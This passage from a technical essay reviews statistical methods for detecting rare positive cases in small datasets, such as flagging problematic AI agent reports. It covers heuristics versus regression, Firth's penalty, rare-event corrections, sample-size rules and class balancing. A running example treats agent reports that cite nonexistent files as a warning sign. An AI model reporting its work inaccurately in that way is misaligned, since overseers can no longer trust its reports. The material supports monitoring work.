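Suppose the true probability is 80%. An unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points falls below 50% in about 7% of samples. A biased estimate that averages 55%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, falls below 50% in 0.6% of samples. Its expected squared error is more than 50% larger, but it leads to better decisions. Friedman used this effect to explain why naive Bayes, which often gives poor probabilities, can still classify as well as more sophisticated methods.

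Lower variance makes errors more frequent when bias moves the average estimate to the wrong side of the threshold. With a 50% threshold, an estimate that wrongly averages 45% with a standard deviation of 2 points gives the wrong classification in more than 99% of samples. If the standard deviation were 10 points, it would do so in only 69%.

Screening for rare problems carries this risk. In Friedman's setting, the best threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined losses from a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and reports with a true probability of 15% should be flagged. The three estimates in the table above then rank differently. With eight reports, the sample share wrongly passes the group when none of the eight is positive, which happens in 27% of samples. The midpoint passes it in 66% of samples, and the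 fixed guess of 5% always does. The midpoint had the smallest squared error, but it passes a suspicious group more often than the sample share does because it pulls the estimate towards a low prevalence.

An operator can avoid this by ranking outputs and reading a fixed number from the top, because moving every estimate towards the prevalence by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking.

No single bias-variance formula has replaced the original for yes/no errors. Domingos notes in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* that machine-learning researchers borrowed the decomposition from the prediction of numerical quantities, and that several proposed rival versions for classification. He objects in the shorter *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* (2000) that Friedman's analysis uses the bias and variance of the probabilities without defining either for the decisions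 themselves. The practical point about thresholds doesn't depend on resolving this dispute.

### Two rules of equal complexity

A rule with fewer numbers to estimate usually has lower variance, but the number of estimates is only part of the explanation. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that differs only in how it calculates each cue's validity. Take-the-best uses all the pairs that the cue separates. The greedy version chooses its first cue in the same way, then recalculates the validity of the others using only the pairs that are still undecided. This takes account of dependence between cues, much as dfan does for fast-and-frugal trees. Both versions produce an ordered list of cues with a direction for each.

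*Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) describes tests of the two versions in artificial environments where the truth was known. The "binary" environment had six cues and the "Guttman" environment had 32. Take-the-best had the lower error in the Guttman environment and the higher error in the binary one. It was unbiased in both, and almost all of the difference in error came from variance.

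Small versions of the two environments suggest why. In the binary environment, every combination of cue values occurs once, and an object's value is its row of cues read as a binary number. With three cues, 000 is worth 0 and 111 is worth 7. Across all pairs, cue 2 has a validity of 75% and cue 3 has 62.5%. Among pairs that cue 1 leaves undecided, their validities are 100% and 75%. The greedy version uses this second set of validities, which are further apart, so a small sample is less likely to make it put cues 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

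In the Guttman environment, the cues overlap heavily and none of them ever points the wrong way:

| Object | Cues present | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 only | 0 |
| B | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 to 5 | 2 |
| D | 2 to 5 | 3 |
| E | All five | 4 |

Suppose the training sample contains only A, C and E, and the greedy version starts with cue 1. That cue decides both pairs that include E, leaving only the pair A and C. Cue 2 is absent from both, so this pair provides no evidence about cue 2. Take-the-best still uses the evidence from the pairs with E, which matters when comparing C with D because cue 2 is the only cue that separates them.

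Gigerenzer and Brighton describe take-the-best as a bet that ignoring dependence between cues will keep variance low. The bet fails in their own binary environment, even though earlier mathematical work, which considered only bias, had singled out environments of that type as favourable to take-the-best.

### How quickly a cue's direction can be learned

Tallying needs even less from the data than take-the-best. Once someone has chosen the cues, it needs only the direction of each one, meaning whether its presence counts for or against. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) calculated how many examples it takes to learn these directions.

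Their examples are pairs of objects in which one object is known to rank higher. A pair is informative about a cue if the objects also differ on that cue. Let p be the share of informative pairs in which the cue, used in its true direction, picks the right object. After n independent informative pairs, the learner adopts the direction that was right more often. For odd n, the probability that this is the true direction is

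e₁ = sum of C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. For even n, half the probability of a tie is added, because the learner then guesses. The chance of deciding the next informative pair correctly is

e₂ = p e₁ + (1 − p)(1 − e₁)

For a cue that is right 80% of the time, one example gives the true direction with probability 0.8. The expected accuracy on the next pair is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. With three examples, the direction is right if at least two of them point the right way, which happens with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Expected accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8%, compared with a maximum of 80% for this cue.

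| Informative examples | p = 80%: direction right | p = 80%: next decision right | p = 60%: direction right | p = 60%: next decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% | 68.3% | 53.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 78.8% | 73.3% | 54.7% |

A second example does not improve expected accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or contradicts it and forces a guess. The direction of a weak cue takes more examples to learn than that of a strong one, but mistakes about it reduce accuracy less. However reliable the cue is, a single example already gives at least 83% of the accuracy the cue can reach.

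Learning which of two cues is better takes more examples. Şimşek and Buckmann give the probability of ordering two cues correctly after one example as 0.5 + 0.5(p − q), where p and q are their success rates. For cues that are right 80% and 70% of the time, that is 55%, rising to only about 60% after three examples. Unlike take-the-best, tallying doesn't need this order, which fits their finding on real data that tallying was generally the most accurate method when examples were fewest.

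These figures don't carry over directly to screening. Every informative pair contains one higher and one lower object, so the two sides are always balanced. The equivalent in screening would be a pair with one positive and one negative. Twenty positives and 9,980 negatives make almost 200,000 such pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each positive appears in 9,980 of them.

Rare cues cause a further difficulty. Suppose a cue appears in 10% of positives and 2% of negatives, which makes it five times as common among positives. With only five positives, there is a 59% chance that none has the cue. The cue would then look like a sign of harmlessness. Someone who knows how the problem being screened for arises would probably not make that mistake.

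High accuracy on pairs is also a poor guide to precision. A cue found in two thirds of positives and one third of negatives is right in 80% of informative pairs. But if 0.2% of outputs are positive, flagging every output with that cue would give a precision of 0.4%.

### Naive Bayes against logistic regression

Ignoring dependence between features also has advantages in weighted models such as naive Bayes. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares how fast naive Bayes and logistic regression, which does account for dependence, each approach their best achievable accuracy.

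With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because it doesn't assume that the cues are independent. However, naive Bayes can get close to its own best accuracy with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues, while logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of cues. Naive Bayes may therefore be more accurate until there are enough examples for logistic regression to overtake it. Ng and Jordan also found this pattern in many of their tests on real data.

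The number of positives needed grows with the logarithm of the number of cues because each cue is estimated separately. If the share of positives with a given cue is estimated from m positives, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 2e^(−0.08m) probability that the estimate is wrong by 20 percentage points or more. To keep the probability of any such error across all cues below 5%, 75 positives are enough for 10 cues, and 133 are enough for 1,000.

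The bound is conservative, and fewer positives are often enough, but five or ten is far below the number at which it guarantees anything useful. Ng and Jordan's result also assumes that neither class is vanishingly rare. The result is a reason to try naive Bayes early, but it doesn't show that the method will work with a handful of incidents.

### The objection that heuristics are extreme priors

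Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that tallying and take-the-best lie at one end of a continuous range of models, with ordinary regression at the other. The comparisons so far have mostly been between simple rules and methods that follow the sample closely, which they argue is a false choice.

The argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst first states how plausible different weights are (the prior) and then updates that view with data. A ridge penalty is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower bell.

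Parpart and colleagues derived tallying by assuming that the direction of each cue is known, so each weight can lie only on one side of zero. The prior on each weight is half of a bell curve with a width of η. As η shrinks, the prior gets stronger and the data have less influence. All the weights approach zero at the same rate, and their average size tends to η√(2/π), whatever the data. A comparison between two objects depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, and these become equal, so an infinitely strong prior gives the same decisions as tallying. A very weak prior gives ordinary regression with the directions fixed.

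They tested the full range of models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the strengths of heuristics. The training sets had 10, 20 or 115 paired comparisons, and each result averaged 1,000 random splits of the data. A prior of intermediate strength did best on all 20 datasets, at every training size. Regression also beat tallying when both had the correct direction for each cue. This suggests that much of regression's poor performance on small samples comes from giving some cues the wrong sign.

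A separate model had to learn the cue directions from the training data. Its prior suppresses the evidence about how cues overlap but leaves the evidence about each individual cue unchanged. When the prior has zero strength, the model is ordinary regression. When the prior is infinitely strong, the model becomes either tallying or take-the-best, depending on how it turns its outputs into a decision. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat regression on 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it on 18. Simple rules had regained their familiar advantage, but priors of intermediate strength again did better than either extreme.

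Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, and that it is better to give uncertain information less weight. The same applies in the example of the eight reports, where the best mixture of the data and the fixed guess always does better than either alone.

Parpart and colleagues identified the best prior strength from accuracy on the test data, which an operator doesn't have when setting up a screening rule. Their simulations therefore showed that a better intermediate model exists, but not that anyone could have found it from 10 comparisons. However, the best strength was roughly the same for all three training sizes, so an analyst might be able to borrow a value from a similar problem with more data.

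The directions in the tallying experiment were also all correct, because they came from the full datasets. An operator will sometimes guess wrong about which cues are warning signs, and a model with fixed directions cannot correct those mistakes.

### Pulling weights towards a sensible rule

If the strength of a penalty is hard to choose, it helps to have a penalty that does little harm when it is too strong. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, proposed pulling the weights towards a heuristic instead of towards zero. For logistic regression, the idea is to maximise

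log-likelihood − (λ/2)[(b₁ − t₁)² + (b₂ − t₂)² + (b₃ − t₃)²]

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are target weights. Setting all three to zero gives the ordinary ridge penalty. For a tallying target, the method finds the single weight that fits best when every cue has to share it, and gives each cue its own direction. For a take-the-best target, each weight is twice as large as the next one down.

In the example of 200 agent reports, the best shared weight is about 2.8. With λ = 1, the tallying target gives cues A, B and C weights of about 3.7, 2.4 and 2.4, compared with 2.5, 1.2 and 1.2 under the ridge penalty. As λ grows without limit, the ridge model gives every report the same probability, while the model with the tallying target becomes a tally.

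Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested the method on the same 20 datasets, with 50 training pairs each, and on a medical dataset with 100 training cases. The medical task was to classify single tumour samples as malignant or benign from nine cues, which is closer to screening than comparing pairs is. Models with heuristic targets stayed accurate at every penalty strength. Ridge regression did well overall but lost accuracy when the penalty was very strong. A target made by shuffling the weights of an ordinary regression was not robust on the 20 datasets, so the benefit depends on having a sensible target.

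The method uses the training data twice, first to build the target and then to fit the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that this could make its predictions overconfident. Taking the directions from prior knowledge would remove part of the problem. Neither test involved a rare outcome with few positives.

### The defence of heuristics

The best-known defence, Brighton and Gigerenzer's *The bias bias* (2015), appeared three years before the paper by Parpart and colleagues, so it isn't a direct reply, but several of its arguments still bear on the objection. Its title refers to what they see as the common error of worrying about whether a model can represent the truth while paying little attention to how much its estimates vary.

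They don't claim that simplicity is valuable in itself. Take-the-best and its greedy version differ in accuracy even though they have the same form and the same number of parameters to estimate, so variance can explain the difference but the parameter count can't. Parpart and colleagues also reject simplicity as the explanation, but they credit a match between the prior and the structure of the environment.

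Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) also argue that variance still matters in large practical problems. They cite an analysis of a contest to predict who would buy insurance, in which differences between the submitted models came overwhelmingly from variance. The most accurate entry was a naive Bayes model. Many competitors had abandoned simple models for ones that fitted the training data better.

Their third argument is that no prediction method is best across all possible problems, so every method, whether it uses priors or heuristics, relies on assumptions that may not suit the problem at hand. An intermediate prior is better than an extreme one if its strength is about right, but finding the right strength takes either data or knowledge of the problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that simple rules suit conditions that may change in unforeseen ways. A penalty tuned on last year's incidents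 may not be right for this year's.

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite ridge regression as a method that accepts some bias in return for a larger cut in variance. They also report early research in which tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, there were no more than ten examples per cue, and the cues were correlated. Most incident files have well under ten examples per cue if only the positives count.

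It is still disputed whether someone with very few examples can find a better penalty strength than the extreme one. With only ten positives, cross-validation can't distinguish between similar penalties, so an operator has to set the strength in advance, just as the author of a tally sets the weights.

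## Simulations: regression with very few positive cases

With only ten positives, fitting a logistic regression can fail before anyone chooses a penalty. Statisticians study such failures by simulation. They invent a population with known weights, draw many small datasets from it, fit a model to each one and compare the estimates with the true weights. Most of this work comes from medical statistics and political science. The arithmetic of small counts also applies to AI outputs, but the specific error rates may not.

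### Weights that run to infinity

Suppose the reviewers of the 200 agent reports record a fourth cue, D, which is present when a report cites a file that does not exist. Two of the ten positives have it, and none of the 190 negatives do. In a logistic regression that uses only D, the log odds for a report without it are about −3.2, because 8 of those 198 reports are positive. A weight of 5 for D would give the two reports that have it a probability of 86%. A weight of 10 would give them 99.9%, and every further increase would improve the fit slightly, so no finite weight is best.

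Statisticians call this separation. It also happens when a cue appears in some negatives but, by chance, in none of the few positives, in which case its weight tends toward minus infinity.

Adding more negatives can fix only one of these problems. If one negative in a thousand has cue D, a file of 10,000 negatives will probably contain several with that cue, which makes its weight finite. More negatives don't help when a cue is missing from every positive.

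Software doesn't always make the failure obvious. UCLA OARC's *What is complete or quasi complete separation in logistic/probit regression* shows that the statistics package SAS warns that the estimate does not exist, but still prints results from its last iteration. According to *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* (2026), the printed weight depends on when the program stops iterating.

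The usual repair is a penalty that David Firth proposed in 1993. It maximises

log-likelihood + ½ ln |I|

where |I| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data pin down the weights. Extreme weights make |I| small, so the penalty pulls them back. For one yes/no cue, this amounts to adding half a case to each of the four cells in the table of counts. Cue D then gets a weight of

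ln[(2.5 × 190.5) / (8.5 × 0.5)] ≈ 4.7

Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A Solution to the Problem of Separation in Logistic Regression*, applied the penalty to separation and demonstrated it on two cancer studies. Instead of the standard symmetrical confidence intervals, they often prefer intervals that follow the shape of the penalised likelihood, which can be very lopsided. For cue D, such a 95% interval runs from about 2.1 to 9.7. The two reports are therefore good evidence that D is a warning sign, but they leave its strength uncertain. Anyone who read only the estimate of 4.7 would think D is a stronger sign than cue A, which appears in eight positives.

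van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, simulated datasets with a single yes/no cue and found that separation became frequent at 16 or fewer positives. Firth's penalty kept the average error in the weight near zero throughout.

### Are the probabilities too low?

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, examined a different failure. Their data on wars held 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, in 1,042 of which the pair was at war. They argued that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of such rare events, for two reasons.

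One is that the estimated intercept tends to be too low. In a simplified model with one cue of known weight, the average error is roughly

(p − 0.5) / (n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of cases and p the share of positives. For 10 positives in 200 reports, this is −0.047, which makes the odds about 5% too low. When positives are rare, the error is close to −1 divided by twice the number of positives. Twenty positives give about −0.025 whether they come from 1,000 outputs or 100,000. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic regression for rare events* likewise stresses that the trouble comes from a small number of events, not a low rate.

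The other reason is that the usual calculation treats the estimated weights as exact. Averaging over their uncertainty raises a low probability. For example, eight reports have only cue A, and one of them is positive. If we treat these eight as a separate dataset, the ordinary estimate is 12.5%. Firth's penalty raises it to 16.7%, and adding the King–Zeng adjustment for uncertainty raises it to 20.8%.

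In King and Zeng's simulations, with one cue and about 28 positives in 1,000 cases, their method predicted probabilities more accurately than ordinary regression for high-risk cases. The two methods were nearly equal for the rest.

Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, reached the opposite conclusion. The fitted probabilities from ordinary logistic regression add up to the observed number of positives, so they cannot be too low overall. Firth's method in effect adds artificial cases, split evenly between positive and negative, which raises the average predicted probability when positives are rare. The King–Zeng adjustment doubles that error.

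Puhr and colleagues proposed two remedies. FLIC keeps Firth's weights but re-estimates the intercept so that the average predicted probability matches the observed proportion of positives. FLAC adds a variable that distinguishes the artificial cases from the real ones. The table gives their results for datasets of 3,000 cases with about 30 positives and ten predictors of modest strength. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

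| Method | Overestimate of average probability | Typical error (percentage points) | Calibration slope: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.84 | 0.51 (0.17) |
| Firth | 18% | 0.97 | 0.45 (0.14) |
| FLIC | 0% | 0.82 | 0.52 (0.17) |
| FLAC | 0% | 0.75 | 0.58 (0.20) |
| King–Zeng | 36% | 1.14 | 0.40 (0.12) |
| Ridge | 0% | 0.60 | 1.35 (0.81) |

The King–Zeng method did worst in almost all of Puhr and colleagues' scenarios. King and Zeng compared errors across the whole range of one strong cue, while Puhr and colleagues averaged over cases as they occurred, most of them low-risk. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between their results.

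Ridge regression had the smallest errors, but its calibration slope varied enormously between datasets because the penalty strength also had to be estimated from the sample. It may be the best choice on average and still perform badly on the one dataset an operator has. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites a study by Riley and colleagues in which, according to its title, such penalties "produced unreliable clinical prediction models especially when sample size was small".

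These differences matter much less to someone who only ranks outputs. The methods differed little in how well they ranked positives above negatives, and FLIC ranks cases exactly as Firth's method does because it changes only the intercept.

### Correcting for extra positives

King and Zeng's other correction is less controversial. Collecting cues can be expensive, so they recommend keeping every positive and a random sample of negatives, usually no more than two to five times as many. The weights stay valid, but the intercept is too high and needs this amount subtracted:

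ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (s / (1 − s))]

Here τ is the true prevalence and s is the share of positives in the sample. If 10,000 outputs include 20 positives, and the sample contains those 20 and 100 negatives, then τ is 0.2% and s is 16.7%, so the correction is ln(99.8), or about 4.6. It lowers a predicted probability of 50% to about 1%.

The correction works only if the positives and negatives come from the same population. King and Zeng warn against comparing liver-cancer patients at a hospital with a random sample of the public, because the patients also differ from the public in their willingness to see a doctor. An operator would make the same mistake by taking positives from red-team tests and negatives from ordinary traffic, and the model could then learn to recognise red-team prompts.

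### How many positives are enough?

A common rule is to have ten positives per estimated weight. A model with three cues would therefore need 30 positives, but the 200 reports contain only ten.

The evidence for the rule is weak. Of three well-known simulation studies, one from 1996 supported it, one from 2007 found severe problems mainly at two to four positives per weight, and one from 2011 found substantial problems even above ten. Van Smeden and colleagues ran 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets each, to find out why the results differed. Part of the reason was that researchers had been discarding separated datasets when they detected them. The cues look strongest in these datasets, so small changes in how a team detected them could alter its conclusions.

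Van Smeden and colleagues also found that ordinary estimates exaggerate the weights. In their scenarios with two cues and six to ten positives per weight, the exaggeration averaged 8.4%, compared with 0.4% with Firth's penalty. Adding negatives while keeping the number of positives fixed reduced the exaggeration, even though extra negatives hardly narrow the uncertainty.

That study measured errors in the weights. The later *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, 2019) instead measured how well models predicted new cases. It concluded that the number of positives per weight is a poor guide to performance, and that the number of predictors, the total sample size and the share of positives together are a better one.

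Riley and colleagues have replaced the rule with explicit targets. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, summarise three conditions: the weights should need shrinking by no more than 10%, the model should fit new data nearly as well as its own, and the data should give a precise estimate of the overall prevalence. The shrinkage condition is usually the strictest. It requires

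n = k / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)]

cases, where k is the number of weights and S is 0.9. R² measures how much better the model fits than one that gives every case the same probability. (With 5% positives, this version of R² cannot exceed 0.33.) *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement* used the method for seven weights and an assumed R² of 0.1, and arrived at 595 patients.

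For three cues and a prevalence of 5%, the requirement depends heavily on how strong the cues are:

| Assumed R² | Reports needed | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 525 | about 26 |
| 0.10 | 255 | about 13 |
| 0.20 | 120 | 6 |

The model fitted to the 200 reports has an R² of about 0.2, and ten positives would be enough if that value were right. But it was estimated from those same ten positives and is probably too high. If the true R² is 0.1, which would still mean fairly strong cues, the dataset is too small.

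The prevalence condition was designed for common diseases and can suit rare incidents poorly. Applied papers often accept a margin of error of five percentage points, as *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* does. At a prevalence of 5%, 73 reports are enough to meet that margin, but an estimate of 5% plus or minus five points is nearly useless. At 0.2%, four outputs would be enough, and they would almost certainly include no positives. Narrowing the margin to one point at 5% prevalence takes 1,825 reports, about 91 of them positive.

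The same paper overstated its number of positives per predictor by leaving out the predictors it had tested and discarded. It began with 23 candidate predictors and 136 positives, or 5.9 positives per predictor. After using the data to choose five predictors, it reported 27.2 and described the sample as adequate. Similarly, an operator who picks three cues out of 30 by checking which ones fit ten incidents must still count all 30.

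Newer methods for choosing a sample size take more account of the chance of drawing an unlucky sample. The older formulas aim for performance that is good enough on average over all possible samples, and Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that they can call for too few cases in some settings. They also describe an "assurance" criterion, which requires that, say, 80% of samples would produce a good enough model. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) also argues for taking this variability into account. Riley and colleagues' 2025 framework uses simulation to show how much both individual predictions and overall performance would vary at a given sample size. Another of their recent methods uses the information matrix to plan sample sizes for precise individual predictions. These methods are better suited to small sets of incidents, but someone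 still has to guess the strength of the cues in advance.

### Balancing the classes

Many machine-learning guides treat the imbalance itself as the problem and recommend evening up the two classes before training. There are four common ways to do it:

- Class weights make an error on a positive cost more during fitting. In the 200 reports, each positive would count 19 times.
- Undersampling discards negatives at random until the classes are equal, leaving ten of each.
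- Oversampling copies randomly chosen positives until there are 190.
- SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial positives. It takes a real positive, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other positives (usually from the closest five), and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.

None of these adds a new incident to the data. Positives written by a language model differ, since the model may contribute outside knowledge. SMOTE also suits yes/no cues poorly, because it creates values between "present" and "absent" that mean nothing until the software rounds them. With only ten positives, each one's five nearest neighbours make up more than half of the other nine.

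Undersampling can make estimates worse. Only ten of the 190 negatives have cue A. If an analyst keeps ten negatives at random, there is a 57% chance that none of them has it. Cue A would then be separated, and its estimated weight would be infinite, even though the full data give a finite one.

In logistic regression, class weights mostly raise the intercept. Balancing the 200 reports multiplies the odds by about 19, so a predicted probability of 5% becomes 50%. A threshold of 50% on the balanced model therefore flags roughly the same outputs as a threshold of 5% on the unweighted one.

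van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE in 24 scenarios. They ran each scenario 2,000 times, with 3 to 24 predictors and as few as 25 positives on average in 2,500 cases. The median AUC never improved on that of a model trained on the original data, and undersampling often lowered it. When 1% of cases were positive, balancing inflated the odds at least 90-fold. That is close to the factor of 99 one would expect from turning a ratio of 1 to 99 into 1 to 1.

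Their example from ovarian tumours shows how balancing can nevertheless look like an improvement if the models are compared only at a 50% threshold, even though the gain comes from the threshold. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. At the 50% threshold, the ordinary model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data raised sensitivity to around 70% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%, but so did lowering the ordinary model's threshold to the prevalence.

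In the simulations, re-estimating the intercept on the original data corrected the average predicted probability, but SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling still tended to make predictions too extreme.

Later work extends the finding to other kinds of model. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues with several machine-learning algorithms, in which training on the original data gave probabilities at least as good as training on balanced data. The damage from balancing could not always be fully repaired afterwards. Andersen and colleagues also retrained models on ten medical datasets, with methods including random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network. Oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01, and all three made the probabilities worse.

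Some evidence favours resampling, however. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites work by Yang and colleagues in which combined resampling methods that preserved the variety of the positives improved the detection of rare deaths after surgery, and the model also performed better on outside data. It also cites Welvaars and colleagues, who found higher apparent AUCs for some algorithms after resampling, though often with inflated probabilities, and describes a scoping review that found the effects depended on the setting.

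These results are plausible for flexible models. In a classification tree, reweighting the positives can change which cues the tree uses, so it may do more than shift the threshold. There could also be exceptions to the negative results when positives are very few, since the ten medical datasets each had about 180 or more. For logistic regression with a few dozen positives or fewer, though, the simulations support keeping the original data and moving the threshold. An operator who wants to try balancing can compare how many positives the balanced and unbalanced models each find when reviewers read the same number of outputs, which removes the effect of the threshold.

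## Contests between cue rules and statistical models on real datasets

The simulations of rare positives mostly compared versions of regression on invented data. In real data, cues overlap and contain errors in ways that researchers did not choose. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore also run contests in which they fit simple rules and statistical models to one part of a real dataset and test their predictions on the rest. Most of these contests differ from screening in important ways, because many involve predicting which of two objects ranks higher, and in nearly all of them positives are common.

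### Choosing between two objects

In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others found that giving every cue the same weight predicted almost as well as multiple regression, and sometimes better. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that distinguished members of Dawes's audiences called the result impossible. They also point out a flaw in the early comparisons. The researchers fitted regression to one half of the data and tested it on the other half, but did not do the same for equal weights.

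In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared regression with two simple rules, tallying and take-the-best, on 20 datasets. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as writing scores. Ten of the datasets came from a regression textbook, so the choice of data did not obviously favour simple rules. Regression fitted the training half of the data best, but tallying and take-the-best both predicted the other half better on average. Take-the-best also looked up only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for tallying and regression. Experienced decision theorists who were asked to guess the result consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

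The regression in this contest had no penalty, and Parpart and colleagues later got better results on the same 20 datasets with priors of intermediate strength.

In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger models: a neural network, two methods that compare a new case with stored examples, and C4.5, a tree-building program similar to CART. The task was to say which of two German cities had the larger population, using cues such as whether a city had a football team in the top league. Take-the-best matched or beat all the other models when up to 40% of the cities were available for training. With more training data, the other models did better.

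In 2006, Brighton traced the rivals' advantage at large training sizes to the fact that Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including those in the training set. Suppose a method memorises every pair of training cities and guesses the rest. With 80% of the cities in the training set, it would have memorised about 64% of all pairs. It would score 64% plus half of the remaining 36%, or 82%, without being able to predict anything. With 20% of the cities, it would score only 52%. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was more accurate than every rival at every training size, and most of the 20 datasets gave a similar result.

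Gigerenzer and Brighton are leading advocates of simple heuristics, and this history is their account of it. The larger contest that Şimşek and Buckmann ran on 63 datasets gives a more mixed picture. The datasets held between 13 and 601 objects, on subjects from biology to sport. With half of the objects used for training, the methods chose the right object in this share of new pairs:

| Method | Average accuracy |
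|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
| CART | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Take-the-best, greedy version | 74.3% |
| Best single cue | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Only 2.2 percentage points separate the best method from the worst. Logistic regression came first even without a penalty, and tallying came last.

The order was different with very little data, and tallying was generally the most accurate method until the others overtook it as training examples were added. Şimşek and Buckmann showed this with learning curves, which plot a method's accuracy on new cases against the number of training examples. They added one pair at a time and never used an object twice, so that each pair was a separate piece of evidence.

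The average curve is harder to interpret at larger training sizes because small datasets run out of pairs. All 63 datasets contribute to the average at one training pair, but only 34 do at 20 pairs and 11 at 100. Part of any change along the curve therefore comes from averaging over different datasets.

The strong result for a single cue probably doesn't carry over to screening with yes/no cues. Many cues in these datasets are numbers, and two objects rarely have the same number, so one cue is enough to rank almost every pair, whereas a yes/no cue leaves many pairs tied.

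The same contest tested the claim that take-the-best benefits from ignoring dependence between cues. In 35 of the 63 datasets, take-the-best did better than its greedy version on some part of the learning curve and never did worse. The greedy version had the same advantage in four. The methods were indistinguishable in 22 datasets, and their curves crossed in the remaining two. Ignoring dependence therefore seems to be a good choice on real data of this kind, though it fails in some artificial environments.

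### Learning curves that cross

A method that wins at one training size can easily lose at another. In *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003) showed how often this happens by comparing learning curves for logistic regression and C4.5 decision trees on 36 two-class datasets. The largest training set had 1.2 million examples.

The learning curves for trees and logistic regression crossed in 15 of the datasets. The trees overtook logistic regression as the training set grew in 11 of these, and the reverse happened in the other four. The same method led at every training-set size in only 14 datasets. In the largest dataset, of patents, the trees moved ahead only after more than 100,000 training examples.

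Perlich and colleagues also calculated how much the choice of training size for each dataset could change the overall result. At the sizes that most favoured trees, trees were more accurate on 22 datasets and logistic regression on one. At the sizes that most favoured logistic regression, it was more accurate on 14 and trees on eight.

Training set size helps to explain why earlier contests disagreed. One comparison of 33 methods ranked them by how often they came close to the lowest error rate, and placed logistic regression second and C4.5 seventeenth. Its training sets averaged 900 examples. In the contest with 36 datasets, half of the largest training sets had at least 12,800 examples.

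Which method won depended on how hard the classes were to separate as well as on the amount of data. Trees usually won on the largest training sets when at least one method reached an AUC of 0.85. Logistic regression usually won when no method got above 0.8. A tree searches for detailed patterns, and in noisy data many of those it finds are accidental.

In screening, position on the learning curve depends mainly on the number of positives, so a file of 10,000 outputs with 20 positives behaves more like a small dataset. One of the 36 datasets, where the task was to recognise the letter A among other letters, gives a rough idea of what happens with few positives. Only 4% of its examples were positive, so the smallest training sets, with about 80 examples, had about three positives. Logistic regression was better at first, but the trees overtook it as the training sets grew.

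Crossing curves are also a problem for an operator who picks a method once and keeps it. A comparison made with ten positives may no longer hold with 100, so it is worth repeating as incidents accumulate.

### Classifying patients

Medical diagnosis is more like screening than paired comparison is, because each patient gets a separate yes/no decision. Martignon, Woike and colleagues have run several contests on the same 11 medical datasets, with tasks that include recognising malignant tumours and predicting who will survive hepatitis. Each dataset has between 62 and 768 patients and 5 to 22 cues.

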